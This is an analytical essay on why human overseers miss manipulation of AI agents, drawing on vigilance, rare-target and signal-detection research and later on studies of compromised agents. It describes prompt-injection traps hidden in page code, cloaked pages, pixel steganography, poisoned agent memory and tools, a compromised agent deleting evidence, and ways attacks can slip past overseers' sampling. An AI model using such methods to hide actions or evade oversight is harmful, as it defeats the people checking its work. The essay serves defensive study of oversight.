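*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint on 356 people, is the most direct challenge to the sensitivity explanation. Participants reported when two small marks were farther apart than a set distance. The marks appeared 40 times a minute in moving visual noise, conditions chosen to encourage a loss of sensitivity, but the data gave decisive evidence against such a loss. A reanalysis of an earlier study suggested that its apparent loss of sensitivity came from fitting the wrong model.

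Klein and Feltmate accept that rare false alarms and lapses can both produce a false loss of sensitivity, but they consider it unwarranted to rule out real losses in every kind of task. They recommend repeating the comparisons that Parasuraman and See made, using methods that avoid the artefact. Hemmerich and colleagues report that the studies following McCarley and Yamani's identified only criterion shifts and lapses as robust causes of the decline in detection. The balance of evidence now favors these two causes. Jane Mackworth and Taylor's forced-choice result doesn't fully fit this account, although lapses could explain some of it, since someone who isn't watching can only guess.

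### Effects on faint and plain manipulations

The cause of the decline matters because each kind of decline affects faint and obvious manipulations differently. The next table compares an overseer facing a manipulation at her threshold (a d′ of 0.95) with one facing a very visible manipulation (a d′ of 5). Both begin the watch with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The sizes of the changes are illustrative, though a 20% loss of sensitivity matches Swets's estimate.

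| Change during the watch | Faint manipulations caught | Plain manipulations caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 99.6% |
| Sensitivity falls by 20%, false alarms stay at 1% | 5.9% | 95.3% |
| Criterion rises by 0.25, false alarms fall to 0.5% | 5.2% | 99.2% |
| She ignores 10% of items | 7.6% | 89.7% |

A stricter criterion barely affects detection of obvious manipulations, which produce far more evidence than the monitor requires. For faint ones, it removes over a third of the few detections she had. The evidence still reaches her, so she would score as well on a forced-choice test at the end of the watch as at the start. If she had instead lost sensitivity, her score would drop, and a change slightly above her threshold in the first few minutes could be below it half an hour later.

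Lapses of attention remove the same proportion of detections at every signal strength. When an overseer who caught nearly every swapped account number at the start of a watch begins to miss some, lapses are therefore the most likely reason. During a lapse, the overseer would miss the new number even if it were in large red type, so an attacker gains nothing by making the change subtle.

Early experiments fit the idea that detection declines more for weak signals. Mackworth found little decline when the echoes on his simulated radar screen were bright and a sharp one when they were dim. Bakan showed people a regular series of flashes and occasionally made one slightly brighter. If they missed it, he inserted progressively brighter ones until they responded. The brightness they needed rose during the session. Bakan described this as a rise in threshold, but since participants had to volunteer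 each report, a stricter criterion for reporting would have had the same effect.

The decline may also matter less than the level at which people start. In experiments by Elliott, participants listened for faint sounds while free to read or write. Their thresholds didn't rise during the session, but they were far higher throughout than those of people expecting a sound. Similarly, in the table, an overseer whose detection never declined would still catch only about 8.5% of manipulations at threshold.

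### How closely agent oversight resembles the experiments

The laboratory study closest to an overseer reading an agent's logs is *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley. Participants imagined that they were cybersecurity officers watching a network. Every 1.5 seconds, they saw four three-digit numbers, each representing activity on a server. The numbers averaged 490 in normal conditions and 510 during malicious activity, both with a standard deviation of 20. One display in five was malicious. Participants pressed a key only if they judged the set malicious.

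The numbers were easy to read, so any difficulty came from averaging them quickly. Someone who looked at only one number could reach a d′ of at most 1. Averaging all four perfectly would raise that to 2, because the average of four numbers varies half as much as a single number.

The 180 participants each worked for 12 minutes. Their hit rate was about one percentage point lower in the last four minutes than in the first four, a drop that could easily be chance. Lapses rose from about 5% of displays to 7%, but participants also became slightly more accurate at averaging, which partly hid the effect of the lapses. The reported size of their errors implies that a typical participant's d′ while paying attention rose from about 1.5 to about 1.6.

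This result is encouraging for oversight, but the watch was short, and attacks on a real network or payment system are much rarer than one event in five. The participants also watched invented numbers that no agent was acting on. Applying this research to people who oversee AI agents is therefore an inference, and how well it fits depends on the details of the job.

An overseer who approves 500 payments in an eight-hour day sees about one a minute. In Parasuraman's slow condition, sensitivity held steady at an event rate of 15 a minute, so by his account these payments arrive too slowly to cause a loss of sensitivity. Someone watching log entries scroll past as several agents work could easily face 30 or more a minute.

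Mackworth's double jump was over within a second, whereas an invoice stays on the screen until the overseer deals with it. When Fraser had people watch for a circle of unusual size, detection declined if each circle was visible for one second, but not if it was visible for more than two. Broadbent had people watch twenty dials for a dangerous reading that remained until they responded, and they were no slower at the end of the watch. Detection should therefore decline less with an approval queue than with a live feed, unless the overseer hurries through the queue.

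A reviewer who judges whether an account number or a line of reasoning looks normal is comparing it with a remembered standard, as Parasuraman's listeners did with loudness. Showing the supplier's stored account number beside the invoice reduces this memory load, because she can then compare the two directly. See and colleagues' analysis offers little guidance on the harder task of comparing letters, numbers or other symbols from memory. Only eight of its 138 conditions tested this, and their average effect was close to the overall mean.

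Manipulations are likely to be far rarer than Mackworth's double jumps. One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people begin a watch expecting too many targets and report fewer as they learn the true rate. If so, an overseer's criterion should become stricter as uneventful days pass, even without fatigue.

Pressing a button for each item probably won't keep her alert. Whittenburg, Ross and Andrews had people watch Mackworth's clock and press one key for double jumps and another for every ordinary movement. Their detection still declined. Clicking "approve" on each legitimate payment is much the same activity.

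Evidence from real work is mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose sensitivity did not fall over time, perhaps because missing a cancer matters far more than missing a signal in a laboratory. They also cite studies of automated driving in which people became worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. Those drivers were supervising a machine that usually worked, which is more like overseeing an agent than reading mammograms is.

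An overseer at work also lacks the continuous feedback that prevented the decline in Mackworth's laboratory. Mackworth could announce each miss over a loudspeaker because he had scheduled every double jump. When an overseer approves a manipulated payment, the mistake may go unnoticed until the supplier asks about the missing money.

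## What rarity does to detection

Even an overseer who stayed alert all day could miss a manipulated invoice, because nearly every invoice she sees is clean and people often miss things they seldom encounter. Prevalence, the share of inspected items that contain a target, is 50% in most laboratory searches but 0.0008% in an accounts department with one attack a year among 125,000 payments.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 2005. Volunteers searched cluttered displays for tools and could look for as long as they liked. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) reports that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a tool fell from 50% to 1%. Scientific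 American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a similar experiment with X-ray images of luggage. Volunteers missed about 20% of weapons when there were 20 in 40 bags, and about 40% when there were 20 in 1,000 bags.

### Radiologists and airport screeners

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening queue, which raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognizing an added case. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%.

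The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. These rates give a criterion (c) of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more cautious about reporting cancer when it was rare. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but with only 50 cases of each kind, that difference could be due to chance.

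The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The researchers could not have raised prevalence to 50% in the clinic without the radiologists noticing.

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports similar effects in cytologists reading cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners. The screeners searched five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many banned objects. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that they detected a larger share of the banned objects in that set.

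### Sensitivity and criterion when targets are rare

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated Wolfe's experiment with 20 young adults. The following table shows the results for the ten who could not correct their answers, with d′ and c calculated from the group's average rates.

| Displays with a tool | Missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
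| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 |

Misses tripled while sensitivity (d′) stayed almost the same. The close agreement in d′ is partly luck, since each false-alarm rate is based on fewer than ten errors, but other experiments show the same pattern.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a prevalence of 1% to 30% with one of 40% to 60%. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores among participants.

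For the criterion, g was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. The negative sign means that people were stricter when targets were rare. This is a very large effect, but g is measured in units of the spread among people, so it doesn't mean that c rose by 1.80. For sensitivity, g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so there was no reliable change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

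The true criterion shift may be smaller than the estimated −1.80. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria. But they expect 95% of future studies to find a g between −3.50 and −0.10, so the direction of the effect is hardly in doubt.

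The result for sensitivity is less secure because Caruso and colleagues counted participants with no false alarms as having made half an error. In a design like Fleck and Mitroff's, that means half an error in 100 clean displays at 50% prevalence, but in 980 at 2%. Someone with no false alarms and the same hit rate in both conditions would appear to gain 0.7 in d′ and 0.35 in c when targets were rare. This could hide a real loss of sensitivity and exaggerate the criterion shift, though it affects only participants with no false alarms.

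Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, where attacks on a payment system would probably fall. The criterion shift grew by about 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that trend stayed linear, a fall from 1% to 0.001% would shift the criterion by only about 0.05, even though the odds against a target rise about a thousandfold over that range, as much as they do between 50% and 0.1%.

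One large dataset suggests that misses keep rising as targets get rarer. Mitroff and Biggs analyzed a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see. If rarity is the cause, detection depends on how common each kind of manipulation is, as well as how common manipulations are overall, so an overseer who often catches fake invoices could still miss the first swapped account number.

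### How feedback changes the effect

Caruso and colleagues estimate that telling participants after each trial whether they had been right made the criterion shift larger, adding about 0.97 to the size of g. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that the display had no target, which encourages people to expect none in the next one. Summary feedback after each block of trials made no reliable difference, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

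Without feedback, the criterion can move the other way. In some experiments, people classify items that vary along a continuous scale, one at a time. As one category becomes rarer, they begin to include milder cases in it, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. After a month with few suspicious emails, an overseer might start flagging slightly odd wording that she would once have ignored, which would raise both her hits and her false alarms.

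In search tasks, removing feedback more often weakens or eliminates the low-prevalence effect than reverses it. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) found the effect in 106 people who received feedback, but no reliable change in misses among 98 who did not. Fleck and Mitroff's participants showed the full effect without feedback, perhaps because they were told before each set of trials how common targets would be. Feedback may therefore matter mainly because people learn from it that targets are rare.

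An overseer would probably soon hear about the legitimate payments she stopped, but not about the manipulated ones she approved. Attacks would therefore seem rarer to her than they are, so her criterion for stopping a payment is more likely to rise than to fall.

### Stopping the search too soon

An overseer must decide how much evidence justifies a report and when to stop looking. In a model by Wolfe and Van Wert, each decision has its own threshold. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, and they give up sooner when they haven't found one. An overseer who has learned that invoices are nearly always in order might approve a payment after checking only the amount and the supplier's name. She would then miss a swapped account number, even one that was easy to see.

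Wolfe compares this to picking berries. A good forager leaves a bush when its yield falls below the average for the field, even though some berries remain. The same habit is harmful in a clinic. A radiologist shouldn't abandon a scan just because other scans are likely to show more tumors.

Early stopping can't explain the whole effect. If people simply examined less of each display, hits and false alarms would fall in roughly the same proportion. In Fleck and Mitroff's data, hits fell by less than a quarter while false alarms fell by a factor of about 12, so the criterion for reporting must have changed too. Kunar and colleagues also note that forcing people to slow down has done little to reduce misses.

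Fleck and Mitroff attributed the misses to hasty key presses. When they let another ten participants correct their previous answer, the miss rate at 2% prevalence fell from 27% to 10%, the same rate as at 10% prevalence. These participants had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity causes many misses in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. The later results from the hospital count against that conclusion.

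Dewis, Hout and colleagues propose a different cause in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026). Sixty people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After one trial in four, the software asked whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. On displays with a target, people's minds wandered more when targets were rare, and people missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, prevalence often added little to their predictions.

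That would mean lapses of attention partly cause the low-prevalence effect, as they cause much of the decline during a long watch. But the models did not all agree, and Dewis and colleagues conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect as well. Participants also reported their thoughts after answering, so some may have said their minds had wandered because they had just noticed a mistake. Fleck and Mitroff's participants often realized without feedback that they had missed a target.

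### The best criterion for a rare target

Some caution about rare events is sensible. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for an observer who knows the prevalence, p, and the stakes. Suppose the evidence from an invoice is L times as likely when the invoice is manipulated as when it is clean. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the invoice is manipulated are L × p/(1 − p).

If the invoice is manipulated, reporting it gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If it is clean, reporting it loses the value of a correct pass and incurs the cost of a false alarm. The observer should report the invoice when the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, which happens when L is greater than

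β = [(1 − p)/p] × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)

If clean and manipulated items produce equally variable evidence, this corresponds to a criterion of

c = ln(β)/d′

Suppose one item in 1,000 is manipulated. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a similar rate for breast cancer in Australia, an incidence of 115 per 100,000. If misses and false alarms matter equally, β is 999, and an observer with a d′ of 2 should set c at 3.45. In a million items, she would catch about seven of the 1,000 manipulated ones and raise about four false alarms, so approving everything would be almost as accurate.

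The next table shows how the best criterion changes as the stakes on manipulated items (the value of a hit plus the harm from a miss) grow relative to the stakes on clean items.

| Stakes on manipulated items relative to clean ones | Best c | Manipulations caught | Clean items stopped | False alarms per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.45 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 0.6 |
| 10 times as high | 2.30 | 9.7% | 0.05% | 5 |
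| 100 times as high | 1.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 36 |
| 999 times as high | 0 | 84% | 16% | 189 |

A neutral criterion is best only in the last row, where the higher stakes exactly offset the rarity of manipulations. Weaker evidence makes the best criterion even stricter. With equal stakes, an observer at threshold (d′ = 0.95) should set c at about 7.3 and would almost never report anything.

People don't follow this formula exactly. If all errors were equally serious, Fleck and Mitroff's participants should have raised c by 1.04 between 50% and 2% prevalence, but they raised it by 0.78. The radiologists in the clinic were far more willing to report than they should have been if all errors were equally serious. At 1% prevalence, their criterion would be ideal if judging a cancer correctly mattered about 80 times as much as judging a clean scan correctly. The 0.7% in the table is therefore a poor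 prediction for anyone who knows that misses are serious.

### How many alarms are false

Even with the right criterion, most alarms will be false if manipulations are rare. Suppose manipulations are at an overseer's perceptual threshold, and she catches 8.5% of them when she allows a false-alarm rate of 1%. She checks 100,000 payments over 200 working days, and 100 of the payments are manipulated.

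| | Reported | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | About 8 | About 92 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The monitor catches a manipulation roughly once every five weeks, and fewer than one in a hundred of her reports is correct. If there were only one attack a year, she would raise about 1,250 false alarms a year and catch an attack about once in 12 years.

The Cato Institute uses the same reasoning to argue that many tests for rare threats may do more harm than good. Whether they do depends on how long the checks take and how much loss they prevent. If each of her reports takes ten minutes to check, the company spends about 168 hours to stop eight or nine manipulated payments, or about 20 hours per payment. This could be worthwhile if each payment is worth tens of thousands of dollars. But someone still has to check each report carefully, even after a hundred false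 alarms in a row.

### When missing attacks is rational

Evans and colleagues point out that reluctance to conclude that a rare event has occurred usually serves people well. Someone who thinks she has seen a flying saucer, for example, is probably wrong. In screening, however, the person deciding may not suffer the consequences of a miss.

Suppose wrongly stopping a payment costs the company $50, and approving a manipulated one costs $50,000. If one payment in 1,000 is manipulated, the best criterion for the company is nearly neutral and would catch 84% of manipulations at a d′ of 2. But the overseer hears complaints about late payments every day and may never learn which attacks she missed. If approving a manipulated payment feels only ten times as bad to her as wrongly stopping a legitimate one, the criterion that best fits her own incentives catches 9.7% of manipulations and loses the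 company money.

*Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned larger rewards. But when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect.

If there is only one attack a year, even an overseer who fully shared the company's costs should let most attacks through. At a d′ of 2, her best criterion would be about 2.4, and she would catch only 8% of attacks. Urging her to report more would cost the company more in delayed payments than it saved by catching more attacks. If better evidence raised her d′ to 4, she would catch 79% at the new best criterion.

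The calculation assumes a fixed number of attacks, but attackers who discover that most attempts succeed may go from one attack a year to one a week. The overseer should then lower her criterion, but she won't know that if she misses most of the new attacks. Attackers can also try the same manipulation on many companies. One overseer's report could warn all of them, so a catch may be worth far more to the other companies than to her own, which has to deal with her false alarms.

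## Whether people notice when an AI agent has been manipulated

In the experiments on long watches and rare targets, people looked for the target itself. Someone supervising an AI agent often has to infer an attack from what the agent does, because the attacker's change is in material that only the agent reads.

### The page a person sees and the content an agent reads

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes online content designed to mislead visiting agents. It sorts this content by target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory or actions; the interactions among many agents; or the human overseer.

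Traps aimed at perception exploit the difference between a web page's code and the text and pictures a browser produces from it. A person sees only the text and pictures, but an agent may read the code itself, including comments, descriptions written for screen readers and text that the page's styling hides. An instruction in any of those places can reach the agent without changing what the overseer sees. Franklin and colleagues cite an experiment on 280 web pages in which instructions planted in the code changed between 15% and 29% of AI-written summaries, depending on the model.

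The overseer's sensitivity (d′) to an instruction that isn't displayed is exactly zero, whatever its length, as it is for any undisplayed manipulation. She could zoom in or raise the brightness to detect a faint signal, as some people did to make out faint text on a phone screen, but neither would reveal an instruction that isn't on the screen.

A website can also detect that a visitor is an agent and send it a different page. A suspicious overseer who opens the same address in her own browser would see the harmless version and be wrongly reassured, so she needs the copy that the agent received.

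Other traps do appear on the screen. An attacker can store data in the least significant part of each pixel's color, which typically changes a value by one step out of 255. Redgrave and Czajka's participants nearly always missed changes of that size (ε = 1), so the manipulation is probably sub-threshold. Anyone can read a product page full of phrases like "the industry-standard solution," but a person who doesn't suspect that the wording will sway the agent has overlooked the manipulation.

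*AI Agent Traps* describes attacks on the human overseer as more theoretical than hidden instructions. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI* quotes Franklin as writing that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept. But a proof of concept shows only that an attack can work, and measuring how often people notice it requires experiments on people.

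### Nine tasks with a compromised agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report the largest of these experiments, which they ran on a platform they call HAT-Lab. They recruited 303 people online and gave each three office tasks to complete with an AI agent. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and about half used AI every day. Every agent was compromised, and the participants didn't know the study was about security.

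Five of the nine tasks involved tampering with what the agent perceived, three with what it remembered, and one with the tools it used to act.

| Task | Where the problem began | What a participant could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | Hidden text in a job advertisement | A German spelling of "University" in the letter |
| Choose a job candidate | Hidden text in a résumé | Praise for qualifications that the résumé doesn't support |
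| Write a medical report | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | A score that doesn't match the patient's answers |
| Assess a candidate's code | A misleading comment in the code | The comment, or flaws that the agent passed over |
| Answer a question with sources | A malicious web page | Invented citations |
| Recommend a software package | A false guide in the agent's stored knowledge | The name of a lookalike package |
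| Book an appointment and a flight | Details that the agent carried over from one booking to the other | Health information in the flight booking |
| Answer emails | A malicious email | Private information in a reply, which the agent then deleted |
| Compare ride prices | A false description of one of the agent's tools | A rival company's price, raised by $10 |

Most of these tasks did not show people the manipulation, but showed its effect in ordinary, readable text. None used a signal below the perceptual threshold, so when people missed an effect they could have checked, they overlooked something visible.

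The email and ride tasks are harder to classify. In the email task, the agent deleted both the malicious email and its own reply, so a participant had to notice them before they disappeared. In the ride task, the inflated price stayed on the screen, but a participant would have had to look up the correct price elsewhere.

### What 8.6% and 2.7% measure

In a questionnaire on each task, Li and colleagues asked participants whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and they counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving an attack. Among participants who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% perceived an attack. Only 2.7% identified it, which also required describing correctly how it worked.

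The 8.6% is probably a share of tasks, although the paper calls it a share of participants. The average rate across the whole experiment was 14.1%, but another table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. These two figures are consistent if most of those 85 people noticed something in only one or two of their three tasks.

Every task contained an attack, so the experiment has no false-alarm rate, and the data are consistent with different levels of sensitivity (d′). Agents also produce odd output when nobody has tampered with them. If participants would have questioned clean outputs at the same 8.6% rate, their d′ was zero. If they would have questioned only 1% of clean outputs, it was about 0.96, roughly that of an observer at threshold.

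The 2.7% figure is less ambiguous, since few people could describe the right mechanism by luck. But an overseer doesn't have to describe the mechanism, because she can stop a suspicious payment without knowing how the attack worked.

The questionnaire may also have alerted participants to the manipulation. After asking what they had noticed, it described the manipulation and asked how serious they thought it was. Anyone who filled it in between tasks would have started the next one forewarned, which would make the low detection rates more worrying.

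### What the warnings changed

Li and colleagues compared three kinds of warning, showing each participant only one. The first was a disclaimer that appeared once, at the start, and only 24% of the participants who received it noticed it. The perception rate was 20.0% among participants who saw a small reminder beside each of the agent's responses, and 25.0% among those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent's output was suspicious and stayed until they acknowledged it.

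A warning may only make people more willing to answer "yes" or "unsure", and the perception rates can't rule that out without clean tasks for comparison. The identification rates suggest that the alert did more. With the alert, 17.2% described the attack correctly, which is about two-thirds of those who perceived something, compared with under a third with the disclaimer.

The advantage of the alert over the reminder is uncertain. The paper describes three balanced groups of about 100 people each, but its results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. With 60 people in each group, the gap between 20% and 25% could easily be chance. The gap between the disclaimer and either of the other two is too large to be easily explained by chance.

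The alert in HAT-Lab also had the advantage that it could never be a false alarm. In an accounts department, where attacks are rare, nearly all alerts would be false, and an overseer would soon learn to dismiss them. Even in HAT-Lab, people in the alert group said they had noticed nothing unusual in three-quarters of their answers.

How much the alert helped depended on the task:

| Task | Perceived something, disclaimer | Perceived something, alert |
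|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answer a question with sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Answer emails | 9.3% | 15% |
| Compare ride prices | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to effort, since reading a letter takes less work than verifying an itinerary. The location of the evidence would explain the difference just as well. A person can find the odd spelling by rereading the cover letter, but the ride price still looks plausible on a second look. Each rate in the alert column comes from about 20 people, and the researchers picked out these four tasks as examples, so the true contrast is probably smaller.

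Among people who missed the attack, those who had seen reminders or alerts often said afterward that they trusted AI more than before. One IT professional said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These people took the warnings, which were meant to make them look again, as a sign that the system was well protected.

Over 90% of the people who noticed an attack with a reminder or alert said they would be more cautious in future. Li and colleagues therefore propose using HAT-Lab as a simulator for security training. They did not test whether people who had used it once caught more attacks the next time.

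### Whether expertise helped

Li and colleagues report an "expert's paradox", in which people with advanced technical skills noticed fewer attacks than general users. With the disclaimer, these professionals perceived 6.8% of attacks and general users 9.6%. The professionals also perceived fewer attacks with the reminder (18.4% against 21.5%) and the alert (22.2% against 26.5%). The proposed explanation is that experts judge the quality of an agent's output and assume the agent worked properly.

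The evidence for a paradox, in which professionals notice manipulation less often than general users, is weak. Across the three groups combined, the gap is about three percentage points, with a standard error of about two. The most striking result comes from the software package task, where none of the professionals noticed anything and 8.1% of general users did, a figure consistent with three people out of 37. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise gave no visible protection.

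Three-quarters of participants had said beforehand that they were confident they could spot problems in AI output, but they perceived about as many attacks as the other participants.

People who trusted the agent less during a task were over three times as likely to perceive an attack (23% against 7%). But participants rated their trust in the same questionnaire where they reported anything unusual. Noticing a strange result could have lowered their trust, so the figure doesn't show that distrust helps people notice. Trust measured before the experiment is better evidence, and it differed only slightly between people who perceived at least one attack (an average of 3.68 out of 5) and those who perceived none (3.96).

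### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

HAT-Lab's participants worked with an agent but never did the same job alone for comparison. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes that comparison. Dark patterns are interface designs that trick users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. They usually target people, but they also steer agents that shop or sign up for services on a person's behalf.

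The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks themselves and supervised recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, let it continue or skip the task. Nobody told them about the dark patterns.

People avoided more of the tricks when they supervised. The rate went up for ten of the 16 patterns, stayed the same for four and fell for two. But Operator deserves much of the credit. When Tang and colleagues had tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. If the recordings showed the same behavior, a participant could avoid 11 tricks by letting the video play. Averaging the published rates separately for the two groups of tasks gives:

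| Tasks | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| 11 in which Operator avoided the trick by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 in which Operator stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |
| All 16 | 72% | 85% |

The five tasks in the middle row are the better test of the human supervisor. People improved on them, but still fell for nearly half the tricks after the agent stopped to ask. Each task's rate comes from only about ten people.

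The improvement may not reflect better detection. Participants often skipped a task because Operator had done something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and skipping counted as avoiding the dark pattern. Someone who skipped every task would have scored 100%. Every website contained a dark pattern, so this study has no false-alarm rate either.

Participants said they had not noticed a manipulative design in 59% of the tasks they did alone and 66% of those they supervised an agent doing. The difference could be due to chance, but the interviews suggest a reason. Four people admitted looking only at the item the agent had selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling.

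The split screen, with the agent's plan on one side and its actions on the other, made the problem worse. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the two, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. The effort they spent understanding the agent left them less for inspecting the page.

The ticked boxes and misleading sentences were on the page in readable type, so people who missed them could have seen them. Supervision also hid some cues completely, because a recording shows only what the agent opened. The person watching never sees a manipulated offer in a tab the agent didn't visit, though someone working alone might have clicked on it.

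Default settings, trick questions, demands for personal data and hidden information also caused trouble for both people and agents, although for different reasons. People skimmed or followed habit, while agents concentrated on finishing the task and sometimes remarked on a ticked box but left it ticked. A supervisor adds the least protection on pages where both she and the agent tend to fail.

### Hidden defects in an agent's code

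Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave people more time, a clear specification and a way to test the agent's work. Thirty-six people who knew the programming language Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, its code passed the check but contained a defect the researchers had planted. Participants knew from the instructions that a pass did not guarantee correct code.

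They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 out of 5. When people missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases, so an employer who relied on overseers to say when they were unsure would have had little warning.

In the task people did best on, the agent had to add up gym members' charges and subtract refunds, but the faulty code ignored refunds. The faulty line was on the screen, so by the side-by-side test this is an overlooked manipulation, at least for someone who reads code well. But the wrong total appeared only if the participant ran the code on a suitable example, such as a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

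Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each defect:

| Stage reached | Number of the 71 defects |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects by other routes. The largest loss occurred at the first of Gaube and colleagues' three preconditions, the availability of information. Participants nearly always checked something, but in half the cases they never produced the evidence that would have revealed the defect. When they did produce it, they understood it 86% of the time.

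Skill mattered more here than in HAT-Lab. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Knowing Python helps a person invent the right test, but it is less clear how it would help anyone notice private details in a flight booking. People also spent longer on the defects they caught, an average of 10.8 minutes versus 5.8 for those they missed. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

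A third of the tasks had correct code, so the experiment could have measured false alarms, but Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people suspected or "repaired" that code. The 39% is therefore a hit rate with no false-alarm rate to compare it with. It also comes from an experiment where two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, a far higher proportion than any overseer is likely to meet.

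### Automation bias when the agent is usually right

The order of the coding tasks seemed to affect whether participants in the study fixed hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. But its direction agrees with decades of automation research, which Dissanayake and colleagues cite, showing that people monitor a machine less closely when it has been reliable.

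In the accounts department, almost every manipulated payment would follow a long run of correct ones. If a single success is enough to make an overseer check less carefully, she will nearly always be checking less carefully when an attack arrives.

An overseer with automation bias may still check some of the work. One HAT-Lab participant compared the first few items with the source and, when they matched, "trusted the bot" with the rest. An overseer who did this with the first 20 of the day's 500 payments would check only 4% of them. An attack at a random point in the day would probably fall outside her sample, and an attacker who knew her habit could make sure that it did.

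Relying on an agent that is usually right can be rational, but a manipulated agent gives the same reassuring answer, so an overseer cannot use that answer to detect a manipulated payment. If she relies on it instead of checking the payment herself, her sensitivity to the manipulation is zero, even when the wrong account number is in front of her. Her employer can raise her sensitivity by getting her to look at the account number, whereas looking would not help if the manipulation were in hidden text.

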